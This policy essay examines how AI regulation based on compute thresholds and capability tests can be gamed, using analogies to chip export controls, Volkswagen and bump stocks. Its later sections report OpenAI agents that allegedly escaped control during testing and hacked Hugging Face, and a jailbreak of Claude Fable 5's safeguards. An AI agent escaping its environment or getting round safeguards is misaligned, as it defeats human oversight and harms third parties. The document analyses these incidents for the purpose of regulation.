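Extremal failure happens when a measure reaches values at which it no longer tracks what it was chosen to measure. Among AI models that score between 20% and 60% on a virology exam, a higher score probably reflects better knowledge of virology. Above 95%, many of the questions a model still gets wrong may be faulty, and the difference between 96% and 98% may depend on errors in the answer key. A legal limit at 97% would therefore rely on scores that may no longer reflect knowledge of virology.

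In causal failure, the regulator's action changes the relationship between the proxy and the thing it stands for. Rich companies can afford more chips and better researchers, and both make their models more capable. A regulator who capped training compute at a tenth of its present level might expect capability to fall to that of existing models trained with that much compute. But the rich companies would still have their better researchers, so capability would fall by less, even if every company complied in good faith.

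Adversarial failure comes from people whose goals differ from the regulator's. A company that would otherwise exceed a compute limit might move some of its work into a form the law doesn't count and end up with an equally capable model. Manheim and Garrabrant compare a related case to the possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

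El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage from optimising a measure depends on how often the measure is very far from the goal. When huge gaps are common enough, optimising hard can be harmful, not merely useless. Compute may well have such gaps, since a small model trained on pathogen data could be far more dangerous than one would expect from its FLOP count. A strict compute limit that pushed developers towards small, specialised models might therefore increase the danger. But nobody has measured the gaps, so this is only a possibility.

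### Redesign, ambiguity and false reports

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a state with a limit of 10²⁶. It could lawfully redesign the run to use 9 × 10²⁵. It could keep the plan and exploit an ambiguous definition of "training" by arguing that 2 × 10²⁵ of the total doesn't count because it is used to generate synthetic data. Or it could use the full 1.1 × 10²⁶ and falsely report 9 × 10²⁵.

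If a model redesigned to comply with the law is still dangerous, the legislature has to change the measure. An ambiguous definition needs clearer wording or a ruling on what the existing words mean. Only inspections and penalties can deter a company from lying about its figures. But punishing a redesign as fraud penalises a company for obeying the law, and rewriting a definition after every lie burdens the companies that told the truth.

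### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. According to Fortune (2023), fast links make chips especially suitable for joining together in data centres, which is how companies train large models.

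Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and transfers 600 gigabytes per second, so it reached both limits. By early November Nvidia had a replacement, the A800. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* says the transfer rate fell to 400 gigabytes per second, while the other main specifications reportedly stayed almost unchanged. Euronews (2022) reports that Nvidia told Reuters the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100.

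This redesign was lawful. Nvidia did it openly, and the chips were slower on the measure the rule used. The company had a strong motive, because it had expected about $400 million of sales in China in a single quarter.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reported that some chips not covered by the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI. The new rule dropped the transfer rate as a criterion and made a processing score of 4,800 enough by itself to restrict a chip.

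| Nvidia chip | Processing performance | Transfer rate (GB per second) | Under the 2022 limits | Under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not restricted | Restricted |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Not restricted | Restricted |
| H20 (a later design) | 2,368 | 900 | Not restricted | Not restricted |

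The Commerce Department also tried to anticipate the next redesign. A buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several smaller ones, so the 2023 rule added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's performance score divided by its area. The rule restricted chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres and has a density of about 6.04. If Nvidia had split the design into three equal chips, each would have scored only 1,664, but the density would still have been about 6.04, so the rule would have restricted all three.

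Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under 2,400, the lowest limit for a chip of its density. The H20 could read data from its own memory faster than the H100 could. This speed is useful for running AI models, and the 2023 rule did not limit it. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 anyway, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue.

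In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the government received a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second now get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of refusal. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X scores about 20,900, so the government seems to have fitted the limit to chips it had already decided to allow.

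The 2026 rule would be hard to meet with a chip made specially for China. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and shipments to China may not exceed half of the shipments to American customers. A chip like the A800, made only for China, would have no American shipments. An independent American laboratory must also check a sample of chips that it chooses itself. The rule gives exporters less certainty, because they can meet every condition and still not get a licence.

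### Volkswagen's laboratory test

American regulators used to measure a car's pollution mainly by running it through a fixed driving routine on rollers in a laboratory. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected this routine and fully ran the pollution controls only during the test. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced in September 2015 that about 482,000 cars in the United States had the software and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

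The EPA's usual laboratory test could not have revealed this. Researchers at West Virginia University had fitted portable equipment to three diesel cars in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT). On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so road conditions alone couldn't explain the Volkswagens' results.

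American law already banned "defeat devices" that weaken pollution controls in normal driving, so prosecutors didn't need a new definition. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. The EU had begun preparing a road test before the scandal, and added it for new types of car in September 2017. The road test was more realistic than the laboratory test, but at first it let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit, partly because measurements outside a laboratory are less precise.

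Carmakers also improved their laboratory results legally, because the European test for carbon dioxide left them some choice about how to prepare the car and run the test. The ICCT estimated that cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in official tests in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015. Prosecutors could do little about this, and the EU replaced the test procedure.

### A single function of the trigger

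American law has sharply restricted machine guns since 1934. It defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock is a sliding stock for a semi-automatic rifle. Recoil pushes the rifle back after each shot and the shooter's forward pressure returns it, so the trigger repeatedly strikes a finger that stays still. In 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles with bump stocks to kill 58 people and wound more than 500.

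The U.S. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had decided more than ten times that such rifles were not machine guns. After the shooting, it changed its view and ordered owners to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in. The Supreme Court struck down that order by six votes to three in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024).

The majority reasoned that the trigger inside the rifle has to reset before each shot, so each shot is a separate function of the trigger, however fast the rifle fires. The dissenting judges focused on the shooter, who pulls once and then only keeps up the pressure. They noted that a skilled sport shooter can fire about 180 rounds a minute by hand, while anyone with a bump stock can fire 400 to 800, close to the 700 to 950 of a military M16. They also quoted a seller that advertised bump stocks as "the closest you can get to full auto and still be legal".

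ATF argued that this reading let people evade the law. The majority replied that a law isn't useless just because it covers less than its purpose might suggest, and that the ban still covered traditional machine guns. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but accepted that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between the two weapons. He said the remedy was for Congress to amend the law.

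The majority also observed that Congress could have defined machine guns by their rate of fire. A limit of 300 rounds a minute would cover rifles with bump stocks, but it would also raise a dispute about ordinary rifles, because a practised shooter can fire one at a similar rate by hooking the trigger finger through a belt loop. Congress would have to specify who fires the rifle in the test. A law based on AI test scores has the same problem, because the scores depend partly on the skill of the people who test the model.

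ATF had long classified forced reset triggers, which push the trigger forward after each shot, as machine guns. In July 2024 a federal judge in Texas relied on *Cargill* to reject that classification, and in May 2025 the government settled with a manufacturer and let it resume sales.

### When nobody agrees what the danger is

Regulators could prove that Volkswagen's cars defeated the purpose of the law because the law limited emissions of a gas that anybody could measure on a road. The Commerce Department's purpose, to limit China's military use of AI, was vaguer, but engineers could still compare how well two chips train a model.

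An AI regulator may have nothing similar. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the limit, and the regulator suspects that it is as dangerous as models above the limit. The regulator would need evidence that the model helps people cause harm, and the Boston trial with 153 novices shows how inconclusive such evidence can be. The company can say that it obeyed the law and that nobody has shown its model to be dangerous. Both sides will then argue about whether generating synthetic data counts as "training", because a court can at least answer that question.

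Uncertainty about the danger also makes avoiding a legal limit easier to justify. Volkswagen's engineers knew their cars polluted more than the law allowed, but an AI engineer who moves work outside the counted total may sincerely believe that the model is harmless and the limit was arbitrary. Legislators who disagree about the danger will also find it harder to agree on a new measure.

Agreement about the danger isn't always enough, though. Justice Alito accepted that a rifle with a bump stock can have the same lethal effect as a machine gun, but he still joined the ruling for the owners because he thought the text was clear. The uncertainty can also hurt companies. If a regulator stretches the word "training" to cover a harmless model, the company will find it just as hard to prove that the model is safe.

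### Which operations count?

Epoch AI examined the weaknesses of compute accounting in a 2025 article written with staff of Google DeepMind, a developer that compute limits could affect. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute, so the other stages hardly mattered. By 2025, developers were using a good deal of compute for work that lawmakers had counted differently or left out.

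The table applies several ways of counting to a hypothetical model. A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

| Work included | Compute added (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Training and running reward models | 1 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| Writing synthetic data | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
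| Training the larger model it learned from | 3 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |

The state laws clearly include the first two rows. A company could argue that a reward model is a separate model with its own total, and only the EU expressly includes synthetic data. The model exceeds the American limit only if the total includes the synthetic data. Although nobody disputes what the company did, it would need experts to argue about the calculation, as did the drink-driving defendants who disputed how breath alcohol converts to blood alcohol.

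Generating synthetic data can be a large part of developing a model. Epoch estimates that it took about a quarter of the pretraining budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which it calls an extreme case. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the data, so part of phi-4's ability came from another company's model. Developers also use models to filter and grade training data, and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, used them to create entire practice environments, so the word "data" may not cover all of these uses.

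Models that learn from other models cause the biggest disagreements about how to count training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the original model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. If a law ignores the original's compute, it understates what went into the small model. If it adds the original's total to every model that learns from it, a spelling checker trained on the outputs of a 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP model would legally count as a frontier model. A legislature could divide the total among the small models, so that each of ten carried a tenth, but a developer could then reduce each share by making more small models.

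Counting every operation equally is also misleading. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored about 10% on a difficult mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71% after it, yet that training raised the official compute total by only about 20% over pretraining alone. A law could give reinforcement learning a higher weight, but Epoch says researchers still don't understand well how much each kind of compute contributes or how the kinds interact. A weight of ten would probably be wrong within a year, and companies would lobby over it.

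Developers can make a system more capable after the work that counts toward its compute total is finished. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code gives a model programming tools that make it a much better programmer with no further training. A compute total can't reflect this improvement, but a capability evaluation can if the evaluators use the tools that customers will have.

Related companies could divide the work, with one subsidiary pretraining a model and another doing the reinforcement learning. California's law combines affiliates' revenue but has no similar rule for their compute. Export regulators faced a similar problem when Chinese companies bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in 2023 with rules that depend on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. An AI law could combine the compute of all companies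 under common control, but that wouldn't cover two independent companies that share the work under a contract.

If a legal limit were based on test scores, the argument would shift to how the test was run. For example, the choice of harness changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Similarly, Kaplan warned that companies could cheaply make a model's pretraining loss look worse.

### Would developers stay just under a limit?

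Distillation, synthetic data and tools are well-documented engineering practices, but that doesn't mean companies use them to avoid regulation. One ordinary reason for distillation, according to Epoch, is that small models are faster and cheaper to run. The claim that companies would split a model's training between subsidiaries to avoid a compute limit should be treated as a prediction about incentives.

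The same goes for stopping just below a limit. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models fell below the American limit. This may look suspicious, but the company has also asked legislators to lower that limit, which would bring many of those models under the law. Without figures for individual models, outsiders can't tell whether any of them came close to the limit.

An unusual number of models just under the limit, and a shortage just above it, would be convincing evidence of gaming. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found this pattern among French companies, where heavier labour laws begin at 50 employees and far more firms reported 49 than 50. Later researchers argued that some firms had under-reported their staff rather than stayed small, so the pattern alone doesn't distinguish redesign from false reporting. Nobody can yet check for this pattern in AI, because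 the leading developers rarely publish how much compute they use.

A developer's incentive to stay under the limit depends on how much compute it would have to give up. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP could get under the limit by cutting about 5% of its compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, it would make up the loss in about 16 days. At that rate, a developer planning 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would lose a year's progress, so it has much less reason to cut its compute to avoid a few reports.

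Gaming also depends on what the law does to those above the limit. Manheim and Garrabrant say that Goodhart effects grow with the effort people put into optimising the proxy. The American state laws mostly require reports, whereas a ban on all models above 10²⁶ FLOP would give companies a motive more like Nvidia's. Studies of how companies behave under the present laws may therefore be of little use in predicting how they would behave under a ban.

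### What the remedies cost

The most direct way to fix a narrow definition is to broaden it, for example to "all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities". The Commerce Department did something like this in 2022, when it extended some of its controls to any other listed item that met or exceeded the limits for chips. Companies complained that the wording was confusing and perhaps impossible to apply. In 2023 the department replaced it with nine named categories of product, which are easier to check but don't cover other products. A developer would have the same trouble applying "all computation that contributes". It couldn't easily say whether to count failed experiments or the training of a data filter, and it would have to decide before training began.

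A legislature could instead keep the definition narrow and forbid companies from arranging their work mainly to avoid it. Tax law often has clauses like this. They are useful when a company's emails show that this was the purpose, but a developer that distils a model can usually give a genuine business reason. Exceptions also cause long disputes. The EU's ban on defeat devices, adopted in 2007, allowed carmakers to reduce pollution controls when this was necessary to protect the engine. Some set the controls to work fully only between 15 and 33 °C. The EU's Court of Justice did not reject that setting until 2022.

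An anti-avoidance clause would also need a purpose that a judge can apply. "Preventing dangerous models" would bring back the dispute over which models are dangerous, which the number was meant to avoid. "Ensuring that someone tests every model built with this much computation" would be easier to apply. Without deciding whether the model is dangerous, a judge could see that splitting a training run between two subsidiaries defeats that purpose. Advance rulings would let a company ask whether the clause applies before it spends money on training, though the regulator would need enough staff to answer quickly.

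Using several measures makes a law harder to design around only if crossing any one limit is enough to trigger it. The 2022 chip rule applied only when a chip crossed both limits, so Nvidia needed to reduce only one figure to avoid it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a compute limit and a benchmark limit each miss 20% of dangerous models and catch 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. A law triggered by either limit would miss 4% of dangerous models and catch 19% of harmless ones, while a law that required both would miss 36% and catch 1%. In practice the errors would overlap, so a second measure would add less protection. With a second measure, the developer also loses some of the early notice that a compute limit gives.

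Keeping test details secret makes it harder for companies to design products just to pass. A week after announcing Volkswagen's violation, the EPA told carmakers that it might test their cars under any conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal driving, and that it would not publish the details. An AI regulator could likewise keep its questions secret, which would also stop developers from training on them. But a developer that fails can't easily challenge questions it has never seen, and a court may worry that it lacked fair notice. The regulator could reduce these problems by publishing the subject, the scoring method and the limit. It could also let the experts of a developer that failed examine the questions under a confidentiality order, but it would then have to replace any questions they had seen.

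Even with these remedies, the law will still need revising. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that it provide for replacing the measure as well as updating its value. Epoch gives a reason to want both. Regulators could just lower the limit from time to time if better pretraining were the only change, but new methods such as reinforcement learning change what the number leaves out.

Each revision makes the law less predictable, though. Training a large model can take months, and the limit might change before a company finishes. Long notice would help, but it would also give companies time to act before the limit changes. The Commerce Department rejected a six-month delay in 2022 partly because Chinese buyers could have used it to stockpile equipment. An AI law could exempt training runs already under way when the limit changed, but some developers would then probably start their next run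 early.

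## How can a law combine numbers with evaluation, and who settles disputes?

A law can use an easily measured number, such as training compute, to select models for testing, then use the test results to decide what each developer must do. Regulators then don't have to test every model, and no company has to give up a model just because of its training compute. The law still has to specify who must prove what, who chooses the testers and what happens when the results are unclear.

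### Testing all, some or none

Suppose developers release 100 models in a year and five are dangerous. Twenty of the models, including four of the dangerous ones, exceed a compute limit. Full evaluation costs $3 million per model, identifies 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The table compares three policies using these invented figures. Its results are averages, so some are fractions.

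| Invented policy | Cost of tests | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 100 | $300m | 4 | 1 | 4.75 |
| Test the 20 above the limit | $60m | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Restrict the 20 above the limit without testing | None | 4 | 1 | 16 |

Testing only the models above the limit costs a fifth as much as testing them all, and it stops far fewer harmless models than restricting every model above the limit without tests. But it misses more of the dangerous models than either alternative, because it misses those that fall below the limit as well as those that pass the test.

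Testing the other 80 models would cost another $240 million and find 0.8 more dangerous ones on average, which is $300 million for each one found. If each dangerous model missed did $1 billion of harm, the testing would be worth the money unless wrongly stopping a harmless model cost more than about $140 million. But if there were 8,000 models below the limit and still only one was dangerous, finding it would cost about $30 billion.

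Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, argues for using a compute threshold as a filter. It argues that a duty to test every model would ruin many start-ups and strengthen the largest companies, while a threshold puts the cost on developers who can afford it.

The argument was based on the assumption that dangerous capabilities would appear first in the models with the most compute. That assumption is weaker now that OpenAI has treated GPT-5 as a higher biological risk than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 probably took more compute. A law could also select companies by their spending on AI research, instead of using a compute filter or testing everything.

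Koessler and colleagues would use compute as a first filter and as a trigger for some early precautions, such as better security. Capability thresholds would then determine when a developer must add safeguards or pause, and risk estimates would help a government choose those thresholds.

For example, suppose a government will accept a rise of at most 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. If ten groups try each year, each with a 0.02% chance of success, the yearly chance is about 0.2%. A model that makes each group 1.5 times as likely to succeed raises it to about 0.3%, so the capability threshold would be a 1.5-fold increase in the chance of success. If twenty groups try, the threshold falls to 1.25-fold. Because such inputs are so uncertain, Koessler and colleagues would use the calculation to help set the threshold, but not as the only basis for it.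 They also want governments and companies to choose the tolerable risk in advance, since a company that has already built a model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, defend crude triggers for the more limited purpose of deciding when process rules apply. These rules govern how developers work, such as by requiring them to register models and report incidents, while substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems. They argue that thin evidence can justify delaying a ban but is a reason to introduce reporting duties sooner, because the reports supply evidence. If a crude trigger covers a harmless model, its developer only has to do some unnecessary paperwork.

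That is convincing for registration. But the process duties that Casper and colleagues recommend also include independent risk assessments, which could cost a small company far more than filling in a form. They reply that the leading developers have already promised many of these measures, but that doesn't lower the cost for a start-up that has just crossed the limit.

These arguments don't address dangerous models below the limit, and Transformer concedes that a filter would miss some. It suggests also covering models with capabilities similar to those above the limit, as some versions of SB 1047 did, but admits that this is "a bit of a fudge". Developers of models below the limit would then have to evaluate them to learn whether the law required an evaluation.

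A regulator could instead test a random sample of models below the limit. Testing eight of the 80 would cost $24 million and have only a one-in-ten chance of including the dangerous one. But random tests over several years would help show whether the limit was too high. The regulator could also have the power to bring a particular model under the law when other evidence suggested it was dangerous.

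### Rebuttal and designation in the EU

The EU's AI Act contains such a power, and it places the burden of proof differently above and below 10²⁵ FLOP. Above that threshold, a provider notifying the European Commission can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model keeps its classification, so an inconclusive case goes against the provider.

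Because Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the act presumes that it matches the most advanced models. Meta could try to rebut this with benchmark results, which would be good evidence that newer models have far surpassed Llama since 2024. It wouldn't need to prove that Llama is useless to someone planning an attack. If Meta succeeded, it would have fewer duties, even though the model would be no safer than when it was released.

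Below the limit, the Commission has to make the case. It can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. An annex to the act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools;
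- its reach in the EU market, which the act presumes to be high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end-users.

The Commission could use this power for a capable chatbot that falls below the compute limit, such as DeepSeek's R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics despite taking well under 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It probably couldn't use it for a narrow biological model such as Evo 2, which is unlikely to count as general-purpose.

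A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only if it has new reasons. It can also challenge the Commission's decision before the EU's General Court, normally within two months. EU judges check whether the Commission followed the procedure, got its facts right and avoided a manifest error. They usually don't redo complex technical assessments, so the Commission will probably settle most scientific disagreements.

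The European Commission can also change the compute limit and add benchmarks without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period they can extend by another three. This makes the limit much easier to update, but the same institution sets the limit, judges the rebuttals and fines the providers.

Outside experts provide some check. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, reports that the scientific panel has 60 members, who must not have ties to AI providers, and that the Commission's AI Office employs more than 125 people. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a model off the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers are new, so judges have had little time to decide how strong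 a rebuttal must be.

### Reviews and auditors in the American states

California's SB 53 has no process for rebuttal or designation, so nobody can exempt a harmless model above the limit or add a dangerous one below it. This inflexibility matters less than it would under a ban, because the law mostly requires reports.

The state's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. Companies therefore know that the number won't change without a public legislative vote, though it may be badly out of date by then.

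In 2026 California also passed two laws about the people who check AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets requirements for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Lengths News. SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations, which assess systems for safety. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly, written before the bill became law, describes a commission that would publish minimum criteria for legal compliance and stricter ones for advanced safety. The commission would also write procedures for suspending auditors.

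Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes. The Illinois law will require this from 2028.

A compulsory audit is worth little if the company can choose a lenient auditor. Suppose, hypothetically, that five auditors each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. A company that could try all five and publish only the best result would have a 67% chance of getting a pass.

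In November 2026, California's expert panel recommended that the state consider assigning auditors itself, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also recommended that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those without enough independence or expertise. A month earlier, Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors feel some pressure to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them.

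*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes similar remedies, including waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. But it says no auditor can yet rule out serious deception by a developer, because audits rely heavily on information from the company. Since systems change constantly, it recommends that findings expire when their main assumptions no longer hold. If a law required only a yearly audit, a company could hold a valid certificate for a system it had since changed.

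Under the November recommendations, the state would set the baseline requirements, and licensed organisations would turn them into tests. UA.News reports that these organisations would give regulators their unredacted findings. This division of work is sensible because elected officials would choose how much danger to allow and specialists would work out how to measure it. The tests could also change without a new statute.

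The panel also proposed letting state officials shut down a model in an emergency. According to UA.News, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the system. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the danger had passed.

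A judge would have to decide what evidence is "compelling", but the dispute would concern a specific emergency rather than a model's general ability. The state would first have to know about the emergency. The panel would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, so even the shorter deadline might leave officials little time to act, and it would not help if the company hadn't noticed the breach.

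### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government forced a model off the market without relying on an agreed measure. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. The Indian Express's *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* explains that filters sent risky requests about hacking or biology to a less capable model.

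On Friday 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employs. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. It also says the government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern.

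thezvi, who opposed the order, reports the government's side. Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Officials called Dario Amodei and complained that he did not take it seriously enough, because he explained why he saw no need to withdraw the model. They later said that Fable could return once Anthropic fixed the problem.

Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some computer code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic warned that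 withdrawing models over such narrow flaws would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026).

thezvi argues that the fix the government wanted was impossible, because a model that can repair a security flaw has to be able to find it. An attacker could then work out from the repair how to exploit the original code. This supports Anthropic's complaint about the demand, but it also means that the government had identified a real route to misuse.

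Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is good evidence that the demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but it doesn't show what the same request would reveal in harder code. Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class, could find severe vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

Evaluators could have tested this directly by giving Fable and GPT-5.5 the same request and the same unfamiliar programs, some with severe flaws, and comparing what each found. Someone would still have had to decide how large a difference justified withdrawing Fable, preferably before seeing the results. A compute limit would not have helped, because both sides accepted that Fable was very capable and were arguing about its safeguards.

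Anthropic sent staff to Washington, where they met officials the following Monday. According to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026), the Commerce Department eventually lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Anthropic would probably have struggled to win in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from the usual judicial review of federal agencies, although a company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional. If the government relied on that act, the officials who imposed the restriction also decided, for most purposes, whether the evidence was good enough. California's proposed shutdown power would give a developer a clearer route to court, and the requirement to use the least restrictive measure would let the developer argue for a narrower order.

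### Suing after the harm

A state can also sue after something goes wrong. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests.

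California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, which cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and says it has shared information with the attorney general (KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026)). No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

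The court can decide this case by asking what the agents did and whether OpenAI took reasonable care. It doesn't need to know how much compute OpenAI used or predict what a novice might do with its models. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected an escaped agent within minutes on 20 September, but the training run continued another two hours before human reviewers intervened. A judge can assess that delay much more easily than the probability of a future attack. The unfair competition claim would have no jury, because the California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that judges decide such claims.

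Numbers still matter when the court sets the penalty. California wants up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents in July, and counting each of those would bring the total to $88 million. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over pelvic mesh implants after the trial judge counted the company's misleading communications individually. Lawyers may argue over what counts as a violation much as they would over what counts as training compute.

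The state is also asking for an injunction and an order to remedy the alleged nuisance, which could affect OpenAI more than the fines. The judge would probably need experts to help define adequate monitoring.

Liability covers models of any size, including those below a compute limit, but it gives small companies too little reason to prevent very large disasters. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the start-up can lose only its $50 million, so its expected loss is $500,000. It would therefore expect to save money by not buying a $1 million safeguard that eliminated the risk. A law could require insurance, but insurers would have to estimate the same uncertain risk.

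Plaintiffs also need evidence, and much of it will be inside the company. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents can make them lose a case. Mandatory risk assessments counteract this by creating records that a court can examine later. A reporting duty triggered by a crude number can therefore make liability more effective, even if the number is a poor indicator of which models are dangerous.

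### Permit, restrict or wait

The law needs a default for when a test is inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report*, quoted in an analysis of SB 53 for the California Assembly (2025), says that early precautions may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared for a sudden jump in capabilities.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, in which case releasing it would cause $1 billion of harm. If it is harmless, releasing it would bring benefits of $5 million a month for a year. As before, a test costs $3 million, identifies 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The table compares the expected cost of each default.

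| Invented default | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | 5% × $1,000m | $50m |
| Restrict for the year | 12 × $5m | $60m |
| Restrict for three months and test | $15m delay + $3m test + $10m remaining harm + $4m benefits lost if the test flags the model | $32m |
| Restrict for three months without testing | $15m delay + $50m harm | $65m |

A temporary restriction costs the least here, but only because someone uses the time to run a test. Without a test, the public waits three months and then faces the same risk. If the chance of danger were 1% instead of 5%, permitting the model would cost $10 million, less than any of the alternatives.

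The best default also depends on whether the developer can take the model back. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for all its customers, so permitting a model like that leaves room to correct a mistake, though some harm may happen first. A company that publishes a model for download can't recall the copies. While evidence is unclear, a legislature could therefore permit hosted models but require developers to delay publishing downloadable ones.

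A time limit makes officials justify continuing a restriction. In federal courts, for example, a temporary restraining order issued without hearing the other side expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side agrees to an extension. An AI law could likewise make a restriction lapse unless the regulator produced new evidence.

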